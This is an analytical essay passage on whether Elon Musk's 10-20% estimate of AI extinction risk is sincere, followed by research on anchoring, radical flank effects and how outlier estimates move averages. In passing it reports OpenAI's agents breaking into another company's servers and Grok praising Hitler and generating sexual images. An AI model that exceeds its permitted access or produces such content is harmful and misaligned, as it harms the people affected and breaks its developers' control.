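| 2014 | Developing AI is like summoning a demon | No AI laboratory of his own |
| 2017 | AI is "a fundamental risk" to civilisation | Funding OpenAI, then seeking control of it |
| April 2023 | The chance of "civilization destruction" is "non-trivial" | Starting xAI |
| 2024 | 10% or 20% that AI ends humanity | Running xAI and suing OpenAI |
| Early 2025 | "Only a 20% chance of annihilation" | The same |
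| April 2026 | AI "could kill us all" | On the witness stand against OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Did not dispute 10% to 20% | Had just listed SpaceX, which owns xAI |
| September 2026 | 10% risk of people "being replaced" | Backing a slowdown while trying to catch up |
| December 2026 | The chance of destruction is "not zero" | Still running SpaceX and xAI |

### As his peers grew more worried

Musk's peers moved towards his view in 2023 and again in September 2026. Someone who wanted to stay ahead of them would have raised his estimate each time. Musk had not yet put a number on the risk at the time of the first shift, so only his language can be compared, and "non-trivial" was milder than his earlier warning about "summoning the demon".

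The second shift is a better test. By mid-September 2026 Hubinger had put the chance of everyone dying within ten years above 10%, and Musk's main rivals were asking for a slower pace. To remain the most worried man in the industry, Musk would have had to say something like 40%. Eleven days after Amodei's essay he said 10%, half of what he had told Rogan. That is a small fall, 0.8 in log-odds, and the two statements may not describe exactly the same outcome. Still, he plainly wasn't trying to set himself apart from the others.

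Musk has become more cheerful about AI as others have become more afraid, and commercial interest explains this better than a wish to stand apart does. He said in July that AI could take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, but that his "philosophical conclusion" was to look on the bright side. He endorsed the slowdown along with everyone else that same month, so he doesn't seem to have been trying to stand apart. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* remarked that his choice to look on the bright side conveniently served his own interests. He had just sold shares in SpaceX to the public, and Tesla is developing the robots that are supposed to bring the age of abundance. He also had a business interest in China, where he has a factory in Shanghai, when he spoke on Chinese television. He also praised Xi Jinping there as a "great leader", according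 to AsiaOne's *Musk praises Xi as great leader in interview with Chinese state television* (2026).

Musk's estimate of the risk never goes up, which raises a different doubt. Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems won gold medals in mathematics, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. Such evidence might move an honest estimate either way, but Musk has never explained why his barely changed. He may have decided that the good news offset the bad. More likely, he now uses "10% or 20%" as a phrase meaning that the danger is serious but a good outcome is still more likely than a bad one.

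His estimate does fit his other statements. If he thinks people have an 80% chance of losing control of AI, and that AI could kill everyone only if that happened, then a p(doom) of 10% to 20% implies that an uncontrolled superintelligence would have a 75% to 88% chance of sparing humanity. Musk seems to believe something like this. He told *Tablet* that his favourite vision of the future was in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which vastly superior machines look after people and help them flourish, according to the translation in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈：人类文明将何去何从？* (2026). It is less clear why he expects machines to treat people so well.

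He has also told politicians much the same thing he tells the public. At a Senate forum on AI in September 2023, he called the danger an "existential crisis", according to a *New York Times* account relayed by The Western Journal. In China that May, he had warned senior leaders that a digital superintelligence could usurp the Communist Party's power, as Dylan Butts reported. He chose the version of the threat each audience would care about, but he didn't reassure anyone in private. In September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz revealed that Musk had given him the familiar odds of 10% to 20%, as TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reports. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, since he could exaggerate to a senator too.

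### The AI he would build instead

Musk differs from his peers more in the remedy he proposes than in how large he thinks the risk is. In the interview with Carlson, he complained that other companies were training their AI to be politically correct and called for a "pro-human" alternative that seeks the truth (NTD's *Musk Warns AI Could Destroy Civilization, Says Google Co-Founder Seeks ‘Digital God’*). He argued that an AI with the goal of understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out people, because they are an interesting part of it.

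This is a weak argument. Biologists find mice interesting and still harm them in experiments. A curious AI might also need only a few thousand people, or records of them, to satisfy its curiosity. And an AI trained to state facts accurately may still pursue harmful goals, because knowing the truth does not ensure good aims.

The argument works well as product differentiation, though. Grok would lose its main selling point if every other laboratory sold a truth-seeking, pro-human chatbot, whereas Musk would lose almost nothing if they all adopted his estimate of the danger. He made a similar case for OpenAI, which he told *Tablet* he had conceived as an open-source non-profit, the opposite of Google, that would guarantee at least one major institution cared about humanity's future. Eight years after OpenAI's founding, he was offering xAI as the alternative to it.

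A company that sells safer AI gains if customers think AI is dangerous but the danger is avoidable. Musk's estimate of 10% to 20% suits that purpose very well. Anthropic has the same interest, and Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is nearly the same, so this interest cannot show that Musk in particular is insincere.

### What he said under oath

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced the most unusual evidence about his beliefs. He co-founded the organisation as a charity in 2015 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its mission by turning it into a business. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026, with Musk as the first witness. He testified that AI "could kill us all" and that he wanted a future like *Star Trek*, not *The Terminator* (Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026)).

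The oath adds little evidence that Musk was sincere, because nobody could prove that he believed otherwise, and he claimed very little anyway. Even LeCun, who called a catastrophe "extremely unlikely" in 2016, allowed that one could happen. Musk did not give a probability under oath.

The statement also helped his case. He testified that humanity could stop AI from "killing us all" only by keeping it from people who hoped to profit from it, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* recounts. The more dangerous AI is, the worse it is for a charity to break its promise to develop it safely. A plaintiff who privately thought the danger was nonsense would have had the same reason to bring it up. If 95 of 100 sincere plaintiffs and 90 of 100 strategic ones would have warned the court of extinction, hearing the warning raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to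 only about 51%.

Musk's admissions are more informative because they hurt him. He acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. He also testified that he had at first wanted a majority stake in OpenAI and four of its seven board seats, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026). He had not opposed a for-profit arm, so long as "the tail" did not "wag the dog" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It is hard to believe both that profit makes AI deadly and that xAI should make a profit. Perhaps he thinks the principle applies only to other companies, or perhaps he argued it more to help his legal case than because he believed it.

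Sworn testimony is most useful when other people can contradict the witness. Musk testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. Obama or his staff could answer that question, but only Musk can report what he believes about extinction.

Savitt suggested that Musk's fears grew stronger whenever someone else was in charge, but did not try to show that they were false. When Musk's lawyers stressed the dangers of AI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that their client, "despite these risks", was building a company "in the exact same space", and told both sides to stop discussing the threat to humanity (Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*).

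Her order also covered Stuart Russell, Musk's only expert witness. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that she would not let him describe extinction or catastrophe. According to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer said at a March hearing that Russell put the risk at 1% to 3% a year over ten years, and objected that the figure had no scientific basis. Compounded over the decade, that is a risk of about 10% to 26%. The jury therefore never heard an expert defend a number close to Musk's, or anyone challenge it.

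The verdict did not settle the matter either. On 18 May the jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted their advisory verdict (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The jurors therefore did not need to consider OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", which rested on Musk's attempts to hire its employees for a rival business (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk accused the judge of handing out "a free license to loot charities" and said he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer).

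The jury also never saw a text message Musk sent Brockman two days before the trial. Musk had asked about a settlement, and Brockman suggested that he drop his claims against the individuals. Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week, according to The Next Web. The message makes it hard to believe that he sued only out of concern for humanity, though he may both detest his former partners and fear what they are building.

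### The early emails

Musk's private messages from OpenAI's first years are better evidence than his testimony, because he wrote them long before he had a lawsuit to win. In 2016 he told his colleagues that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (Tom's Hardware). His colleagues already shared his worry and he had no public to impress, so although he may have wanted to hurry them along, the simplest explanation is that he meant what he wrote.

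However, the email is about who would control a powerful AI, and a tyrant's AI would not have to kill anyone. Musk's quarrel with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, is closer to the question of extinction. Musk says he often stayed at Page's house and talked with him about AI dozens of times. At Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley, he told Page that they had to make sure humans survived, rather than leaving only machine consciousness behind. Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone prejudiced in favour of his own species. Musk told this story in court, where he traced OpenAI's existence to the insult (Fortune (2026)), and again to *Tablet* in December.

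Another guest, the physicist Max Tegmark, supports the outline of this account. He described the argument in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, before Musk sued OpenAI. Musk had given $10 million to the institute Tegmark runs, so Tegmark is an ally, but he had little reason to invent a private argument about machine consciousness. Musk was therefore probably telling a close friend the same thing he was telling the public, even though it strained the friendship.

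The emails also suggest that Musk wanted control of the technology he feared. In 2017 he and his co-founders agreed that OpenAI needed more money than donations could provide, and they discussed a for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. They added that he had said he didn't want such control, but that the negotiation had shown them it was "extremely important" to him (ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). OpenAI (2024) says that he demanded a majority of the equity and to be chief executive that autumn, and that it refused.

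Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and had proposed merging it with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He also recalled that when the founders discussed what would happen to Musk's control after his death, Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman was a defendant with a company to protect, so his recollection deserves some caution. Musk answered that new shareholders would have diluted his stake, as they had at Tesla, where he now owns about 15%.

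Both sides agree that Musk wanted control at the start, but they disagree about whether he would have given it up. Wanting control doesn't show that his fear was fake. Someone terrified of AI who trusted only himself would want control, but so would someone who just expected AI to be worth a fortune. Leaving control to one's children is harder to explain as a safety measure.

### What he has paid for his belief

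Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. This was a small part of a fortune that already exceeded $10 billion, but OpenAI was a charity that could not pay him a return, and few executives took AI risk seriously at the time. His $10 million gift to Tegmark's institute paid for research on keeping AI safe and gave him no stake in any company. These gifts are good evidence that he was worried a decade ago, though he stopped funding OpenAI during the struggle over who would run it.

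xAI's record is much harder to reconcile with a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. In July 2025, shortly before the company presented Grok 4 as the smartest AI in the world, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and critics accused xAI of putting speed before safety (Fortune (2025)). Grok has also posted racist messages and generated sexual images of real adults and of children, as Axios noted during the trial. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it for a time.

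Stopping a chatbot from insulting people and stopping an AI from exterminating them are very different problems, but both depend on getting a model to behave as its makers intend. Although an engineer could neglect the first while working hard on the second, a company that can't stop its model from praising Hitler has little reason to trust it with more responsibility. When Savitt asked Musk about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a developer describes a model's risks and tests, Musk smiled and asked why it would be a card. xAI publishes its own such documents and calls them model cards. Musk may have been teasing the lawyer, but someone who fears extinction might be expected to know how his main rival tests for danger.

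He also cannot blame his shareholders. He holds more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX, and he told *The Economist* that he needs them to ensure the company pursues a colony on Mars even if this lowers short-term profits. He could use the same votes to make it pursue safety at the expense of profits.

Musk gave up little by supporting the slowdown of September 2026. In the CCTV interview, he said that Grok 4.7 was not as good as Anthropic's newest model, but that his company released a new model every month or two and would probably catch up with the leaders in 2027. A company in that position gains when the leaders slow down, unless it has to slow down equally. Similarly, in March 2023, a six-month pause for the most advanced laboratories would have given xAI six months to get started.

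His proposals for regulation have a similar advantage. In July he suggested that leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, should have a week or two to inspect one another's models before release and report any dangers to both governments. He told CCTV that the two countries might set up a working group, since neither could regulate AI alone. Mutual inspection is a sensible idea, because competitors have the skill and the motive to find faults. Zhao reports that Musk also argued that officials lack the technical background to judge a model. Inspection would also give the laboratory in fourth place an early look at the best work of the other three, but Musk would have to open his own models to people he dislikes. He said that he and Altman might need to put aside their differences "for the good of the world".

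Musk very likely believes that AI could destroy humanity, and very likely believed it before it was useful to him. The evidence that he means his 10% to 20% estimate literally is much weaker. There is little sign that his belief has made his own laboratory more careful than its rivals.

### Why he builds what he fears

Musk's explanation is that AI will arrive with or without him, so he had better take part and try to influence it. The idea goes back to OpenAI's beginnings. He testified that in 2015 Google had the money, the computers and the talent, and "there was no counterbalance". The exhibits that The Verge (2026) lists include his emails with Altman from that summer, in which Altman set out a five-part plan for the new laboratory.

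Critics have never been convinced that Musk's warning is sincere. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) said that he had long played it both ways, and Fong's *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI* described a kind of schizophrenia in executives who promise abundance from robots while warning that AI may escape control. OpenAI believes he attacks it to help xAI.

The most damaging reply came from Musk's own expert witness, Russell, who told the court that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity (SecurityWeek). *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* describes Russell as fearing an arms race. If Russell is right, every lab founded as a counterweight also adds a competitor to that race. By Musk's account, this has already happened once, since he created OpenAI to protect humanity from Google and then had to create xAI to protect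 it from OpenAI.

Joining the race reduces the risk only if the newcomer is sufficiently safer than its rivals. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% if any other laboratory builds superintelligence first, but 10% if xAI does, which is a generous assumption about the company that makes Grok. If xAI has a one-in-five chance of being first, its entry lowers the overall risk by 2 percentage points. But another competitor also leaves every laboratory less time for testing. If that adds more than 2 points to the risk, xAI's entry makes extinction more likely overall.

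Musk's warning could be sincere even if it is wrong. Building xAI is weaker evidence against his sincerity than it first appears. If he can't stop AI, staying out of the race won't save him from it, and taking part will make him richer if humanity survives. He would have that reason to build whether he put the risk at 20% or at zero.

Musk's conduct can't show whether his warning is sincere or self-interested until he gives something up for it. So far he has asked the industry to slow down only when his own laboratory was just starting or behind. If Grok catches up in 2027, he will be able to ask for a slowdown that would set xAI back as much as any other laboratory.

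## How do outlying estimates affect the estimates of everyone else?

Musk took his first p(doom) from Hinton. An extreme estimate can spread in the same way, and it can also influence people who reject it. It may anchor later guesses, pulling them towards it, or widen the range of views so that a position in between looks sensible. An alarming campaigner may make a milder one easier to support. If somebody averages everyone's estimates, one extreme number can move the result without changing anyone's mind. All of this can happen whether or not the person giving the extreme estimate believes it.

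### How far a comparison can move an estimate

The strongest evidence of anchoring comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament, which asked 912 college graduates about the same dangers. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director says he wondered at first whether he had learned anything by asking the experts.

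The institute then surveyed the same people again and gave them a list of ten events with their true probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time, participants had to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe. Their median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, and their median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

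The new AI figure, 1 in 30 million, is 600,000 times smaller than the old one. In log-odds, it fell by about 13 units, nearly twice the distance between the 0.01% attributed to LeCun and Musk's 10% to 20%. Even LeCun's figure is 3,000 times higher than the new one.

But the institute changed two things at once. It showed people the comparisons, and it asked for odds instead of the percentages they had given before. People tend to choose percentages between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. The institute then repeated the exercise without the rarest events on the list, and several people picked the lowest probability still on it. Karger said these people might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low.

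People who call themselves optimists can also give high estimates of the risk. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that she had to be an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at around 15%. Most of the experts in his tournament would have called that estimate pessimistic.

The institute's list of comparisons didn't include anyone's p(doom), so the experiment doesn't show that a contrarian's estimate would have the same effect. But public figures often make similar comparisons themselves. LeCun considers doom far less likely than nuclear war, while the Center for AI Safety's statement lists the two together. A listener with no opinion could easily form a different estimate after hearing each.

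By the time of the interview, the institute had not tested the list on experts or superforecasters. An employee, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected the list to affect them less, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If the list lowered an expert's odds by a factor of only 100, an estimate of 3% would become 0.03%.

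### People who already have an opinion

Extreme estimates seem to have much less influence on people who have thought about the question. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters saw each other's numbers and earned money for persuading one another. In their first, private estimates, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

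The gap between the experts and the superforecasters shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but in log-odds only from 2.5 to 2.1. The superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts, whereas anchoring on the experts' higher number would have pulled them closer. Karger and colleagues concluded that four months of discussion had not materially moved either side. Karger thought that news about AI safety during those months might explain why the experts changed their minds.

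The format may have been partly to blame. One participant remembered arguing with a dozen mostly anonymous people and usually waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Some of the exchanges Karger read were about whom to trust. An expert would cite the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would refuse to anchor on them, answering that they were one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

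In a later project, the institute gave participants more time and closer contact. It brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI (with a typical estimate of 25% by 2100) and half sceptical (0.1%), who each spent between 50 and 100 hours on the subject. According to Rodriguez and Harris, Karger believed that they understood one another's arguments by the end, but they had hardly converged.

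The two groups agreed on more than their estimates implied. Both thought that AI would very probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Both also saw a substantial chance that AI would cause extinction, or a collapse in which at least half of humanity dies, within the next thousand years. The worried group put it at 40% and the sceptics at 30%, so they disagreed largely about timing. Someone who heard only "25%" and "0.1%" would not have known this, and might have settled on a number in between that neither group's reasoning supports.

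Written arguments don't appear to have much more effect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read texts about AI safety. They mostly liked the texts, especially Stuart Russell's piece on alignment, but their concern rose only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant.

Studies of this kind can also mislead in the other direction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who completed surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment, fourteen times the median of the researchers surveyed in 2023. But people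 who attend such an event are probably worried already, and they were asked to assume that nobody tries to slow AI down.

An outlying estimate is likely to have the most influence on people who are new to the subject. Axios described millions of people discovering in September 2026 that researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction. The figures they saw were 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, which gave those who had never considered the question a number to start from. The lowest of these figures equaled the highest median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where medians ranged from 5% to 10% depending on how the question was worded.

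### The appeal of the middle

People often choose a middle option because it is in the middle, which researchers call the compromise effect. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, one group chose between two cameras and split evenly. A second group could also choose a third, much more expensive camera, and most of them took the one now in the middle. Choosing the middle option is reasonable enough for a shopper who doesn't know what a good camera costs and assumes that the shop stocks a sensible range.

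The same habit would make an extinction risk estimate of 10% or 20% attractive to anyone who has heard both "zero" and "almost certain". This would be a poor way to form a belief, since anyone can extend the range by making a wild claim. Nobody seems to have tested whether people choose a p(doom) this way.

What counts as a moderate estimate also changes over time. A commenter on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, an online essay about AI safety, recalled that an estimate of 5% risk, with human-level AI arriving around 2050, sounded very moderate before ChatGPT. In the autumn of 2026 the same estimate would have sounded relaxed. An observer who calls someone a moderate may therefore be describing other people's estimates more than that person's own.

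In 2024, Yampolskiy's estimate made a one-in-five chance of everyone dying look cautious. After Musk put the risk at 10% to 20%, Yampolskiy told *Business Insider* that this was "too conservative" and gave a figure of 99.999999%. IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care* reported the exchange as a disagreement between a worried expert and a businessman who wanted to carry on. The headline of Windows Central's *AI safety researcher warns there's a 99.999999% probability AI will end humanity* described Musk as "conservatively" reducing the danger to 20%.

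On the log-odds scale, Yampolskiy's estimate is about 20 units above Musk's, while LeCun's 0.01% is only 7 or 8 units below it. Musk's estimate looks like the middle one partly because readers think in percentages. The exchange changed how journalists described Musk's view, but there is no sign that it changed the view itself, since his later estimates were no higher.

Yampolskiy also didn't see why Musk would build the technology at all, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would be equally bad whoever made it. This objection doesn't depend on a probability estimate, so it is just as strong if the risk is 20%.

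### Executives between the camps

AI company executives often present themselves as neither doomers nor dismissers. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025, the same year he gave a 25% chance of things going really badly. His 2026 essay on the adolescence of technology also warned against "doomerism", and then described several ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The press encourages people to present themselves this way when it sorts them into two camps, as Euronews did in the title of *Doomers vs boosters* (2026).

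Amodei's estimate of 25% is in the middle only if Yampolskiy and LeCun are the ends of the range. It is five times the median estimate of the researchers surveyed in 2023. But unlike most people called doomers, he thinks a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, and he is building the technology.

Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer and a signatory of the 2023 statement on extinction, took a similar position without giving a number. *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, August 2026) quoted her as putting the chance of extinction at "not zero" and adding that anything more precise "is just me guessing". She also said it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk.

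The same headline reported that Ibrahim disagreed with Musk's predictions. She was disputing his forecast that AI and robots will make goods so cheap that "money won't matter in 2036", though a hurried reader would assume the headline meant his odds of extinction. She objected that nobody can predict the future in that much detail, which applies equally to the forecast by Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, that millions of people will live in space by 2045. She gave no opinion on Musk's 10% to 20%, and "not zero" is compatible with both that estimate and LeCun's 0.01%.

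Royle also framed the interview as a choice between doomsday and paradise, with Ibrahim sceptical of both. Ibrahim herself said that reducing the risks and making the most of the opportunity "go hand in hand". A journalist can put a person in the middle by presenting an extreme on either side of her.

An executive has obvious reasons to want a position between the extremes. A company that says its product is harmless will look careless after an accident, and one that says its product will probably kill everyone will have trouble explaining why it sells the product. But nobody has shown that executives choose their estimates for this reason, or that other people's extreme estimates influence them. The experiments on anchoring used members of the public, and the long debates involved forecasters, researchers and other specialists. The estimates of Musk, Hinton and Amodei lie close together,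 and only Musk has said where he got his. The three may have anchored on one another, they may all have wanted to sound moderate, or they may have read the same evidence in the same way.

### Do radicals make moderates more popular?

Campaigners have argued for decades about whether extremists, whom sociologists call a radical flank, help or harm the moderates on their own side. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants.

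In the first experiment, participants read about an animal rights group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was always the same. The researchers varied the first group's aims, which were either to improve factory farms or to end all use of animals for food. They separately varied its tactics, so some participants read that it held peaceful marches, and others read that it had doused streets and delivery trucks with blood and entrails and that some activists advocated violence against farmers. The second experiment did the same for climate change. The radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics included throwing stones and bottles at oil company employees' cars.

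| What participants rated | First group peaceful | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the moderate animal rights group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the moderate climate group | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate climate group | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Radical tactics made the moderate group look less radical by contrast, and people then identified with it more. The gains were small, with support for the moderates rising by about a seventh of a standard deviation in each experiment. The group that used the tactics lost a lot of support. In the animal rights experiment, its support fell by almost a full point, about four times as much as the moderates gained.

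Radical aims did not significantly change support for either moderate group, though they somewhat raised identification with the moderate animal rights group. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public takes actions more seriously than mission statements. Yampolskiy's p(doom) of 99.99% is a claim rather than an action, so if the result carries over, the number alone should do little to make people who say 10% more popular.

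The design also made a contrast more likely, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants read about one group immediately after the other, whereas in real life weeks may pass, and people may remember only that some animal rights activists are violent.

Later studies give the idea some further support. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read invented newspaper articles about protests over a British university's catering and over fracking in the United States. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the first experiment, but in the second it only reduced support for the radicals. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022 suggested that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. Other events in the fortnight between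 surveys could also have changed people's views, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment.

Some events in AI fit this pattern, but there is no good test of it. Within days of Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate, Amodei asked for a slower pace, and his main rivals agreed. His request was moderate compared with the bill to pause AI development that Bernie Sanders was preparing. But the attack on Hugging Face and public anger about data centres might have led the industry to support a slower pace anyway.

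### When an extreme ally does harm

An extremist may also discredit everyone on the same side. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments on protests for animal rights, for Black Lives Matter and against Donald Trump. Extreme tactics reduced support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes similar results from six experiments by Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff. They call this the activist's dilemma because the same tactics attract publicity.

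Willer and Feinberg worked on both lines of research, and the findings can be reconciled. People dislike a group that uses radical tactics, and may like its cause less if that group is all they know of it. If they then meet a polite group with similar aims, they like it more by comparison. In the 2022 experiments, radical tactics did not measurably reduce support for animal welfare or climate policy in general.

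In the research on protest, extreme tactics include inflammatory rhetoric as well as blocking traffic and damaging property. A sufficiently shocking statement about extinction might therefore act as an extreme tactic. If so, it would reduce support for the speaker, and it could help or harm milder critics of AI, depending on whether listeners distinguish them from the speaker.

Opponents have a reason to blur the difference between moderates and extremists. LeCun's complaint that Amodei and Altman say "AI can kill us all" makes the two harder to distinguish from blunter researchers. If the public believes that everyone who wants regulation expects to be dead in ten years, moderates no longer benefit from the contrast with extremists. Moderates can protect themselves by disowning the extremists. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that the campaign groups Stop AI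 and PauseAI both condemned violence when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist.

Some people who work on AI policy think their colleagues rely too much on the hope that radical proposals will make other proposals look reasonable. *tlevin's shortform*, a widely discussed online note, warns that radical proposals can make "you, your allies, and your ideas look unreasonable", and recommends small wins that are hard to reverse. tlevin admits to knowing of little systematic evidence for either view.

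Moderates can also lend respectability to people more reckless than themselves. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* describes miners in a collapsing cave. Some want to leave and others want to keep digging. After a rock falls, the moderates persuade the diggers to wear helmets, and everyone stays in the cave. Whether the analogy is fair to AI companies' safety work depends on whether AI development is that dangerous, which the two sides dispute.

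Alarming claims may fail to interest people. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a newcomer to AI safety, the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. Human extinction made them least willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. But willingness to act is different from belief, since people could be convinced that extinction is likely and feel they can do nothing about it.

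Extreme statements might also harden opponents' views. LeCun's language became harsher as others grew more alarmed, but the sceptics who spent up to 100 hours with worried forecasters kept roughly the same estimates.

### What one number does to an average

An outlier can change a group's published estimate without changing anyone else's mind. The best-known speakers have given estimates close to 0.01%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 99.99%. They meant different things by doom and gave their figures in different years, so an average of these five numbers shows only how sensitive the averaging method is to outliers and isn't a forecast.

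The mean is the sum of the five estimates divided by five, and the median is the middle estimate. To get the geometric mean of odds, we convert each probability to odds, multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root, which is equivalent to averaging the log-odds. Here the log-odds are −9.2, −1.7, −1.4, −1.1 and 9.2. Their average is −0.84, which corresponds to a probability of 30%.

| Estimates included | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
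|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 32% | 20% | 30% |
| Without 0.01% | 40% | 22.5% | 78% |
| Without 99.99% | 15% | 17.5% | 3.4% |
| Without either | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 99.999999% in place of 99.99% | 32% | 20% | 73% |
| 0.4% in place of 0.01% | 32% | 20% | 47% |

Whoever chooses the experts can thus get a result as low as 3.4% or as high as 78% from nearly the same list. The geometric mean of odds for all five looks moderate only because the two extreme estimates happen to cancel out.

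The last two rows show the effect of uncertainty in the sources. Replacing Yampolskiy's 99.99% with the 99.999999% given in some reports hardly changes the mean, but it raises the geometric mean of odds from 30% to 73%. LeCun's remark about nuclear war could mean about 0.4%, and using that instead of 0.01% raises the geometric mean of odds from 30% to 47%.

An estimate of exactly zero is even worse, because it makes the geometric mean of odds zero whatever everyone else says. Some participants in the 2022 tournament, most of them superforecasters, answered zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an independent analysis of the tournament, left those answers out when it pooled the forecasts, on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident. The participants probably only meant that the risk was extremely low. Excluding their answers makes mathematical sense, but it removes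 the most sceptical people and so raises the pooled estimate.

When most estimates are low, high outliers move the mean more than low ones do. If 100 people say 5% and one more says 0%, the mean falls to 4.95%. If the newcomer says 100% instead, it rises to 5.9%, a change nineteen times as large. This helps explain why researchers' estimates in the 2023 survey had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The median is much harder to manipulate, but it doesn't reflect how strongly the people at either end hold their views, or why.

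### People who never move

Averages treat estimates as fixed, but people talk to one another. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen devised a simple model of how opinions change when some people are more stubborn than others. Each person's next estimate is

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0).

Here xᵢ(0) is person i's original estimate, wᵢⱼ is the weight they give to person j, and λᵢ is their openness to influence. This ranges from 0, where they never change their estimate, to 1, where they give their original estimate no continuing weight.

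Suppose a sceptic always says 0% and an alarmist always says 90%. Ann starts at 5% and Ben at 20%. In each round, Ann and Ben each give the other's estimate 60% of the weight. Ann gives the sceptic 30% and the alarmist 10%, while Ben gives the sceptic 10% and the alarmist 30%. If both are completely open to influence, Ann moves from 5% to 21% after one round and 27% after two, and ends at 39%. Ben ends at 51%. They would end at the same numbers wherever they started, because the result depends only on the fixed estimates of the sceptic and the alarmist and the weight each of them gets.

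| Situation | Ann ends at | Ben ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Completely open, alarmist says 90% | 39% | 51% |
| Completely open, alarmist says 50% | 22% | 28% |
| Half attached to their first estimates (λ = ½), alarmist says 90% | 15% | 28% |
| Half attached, and both give the alarmist's share of attention to the sceptic | 6% | 12% |

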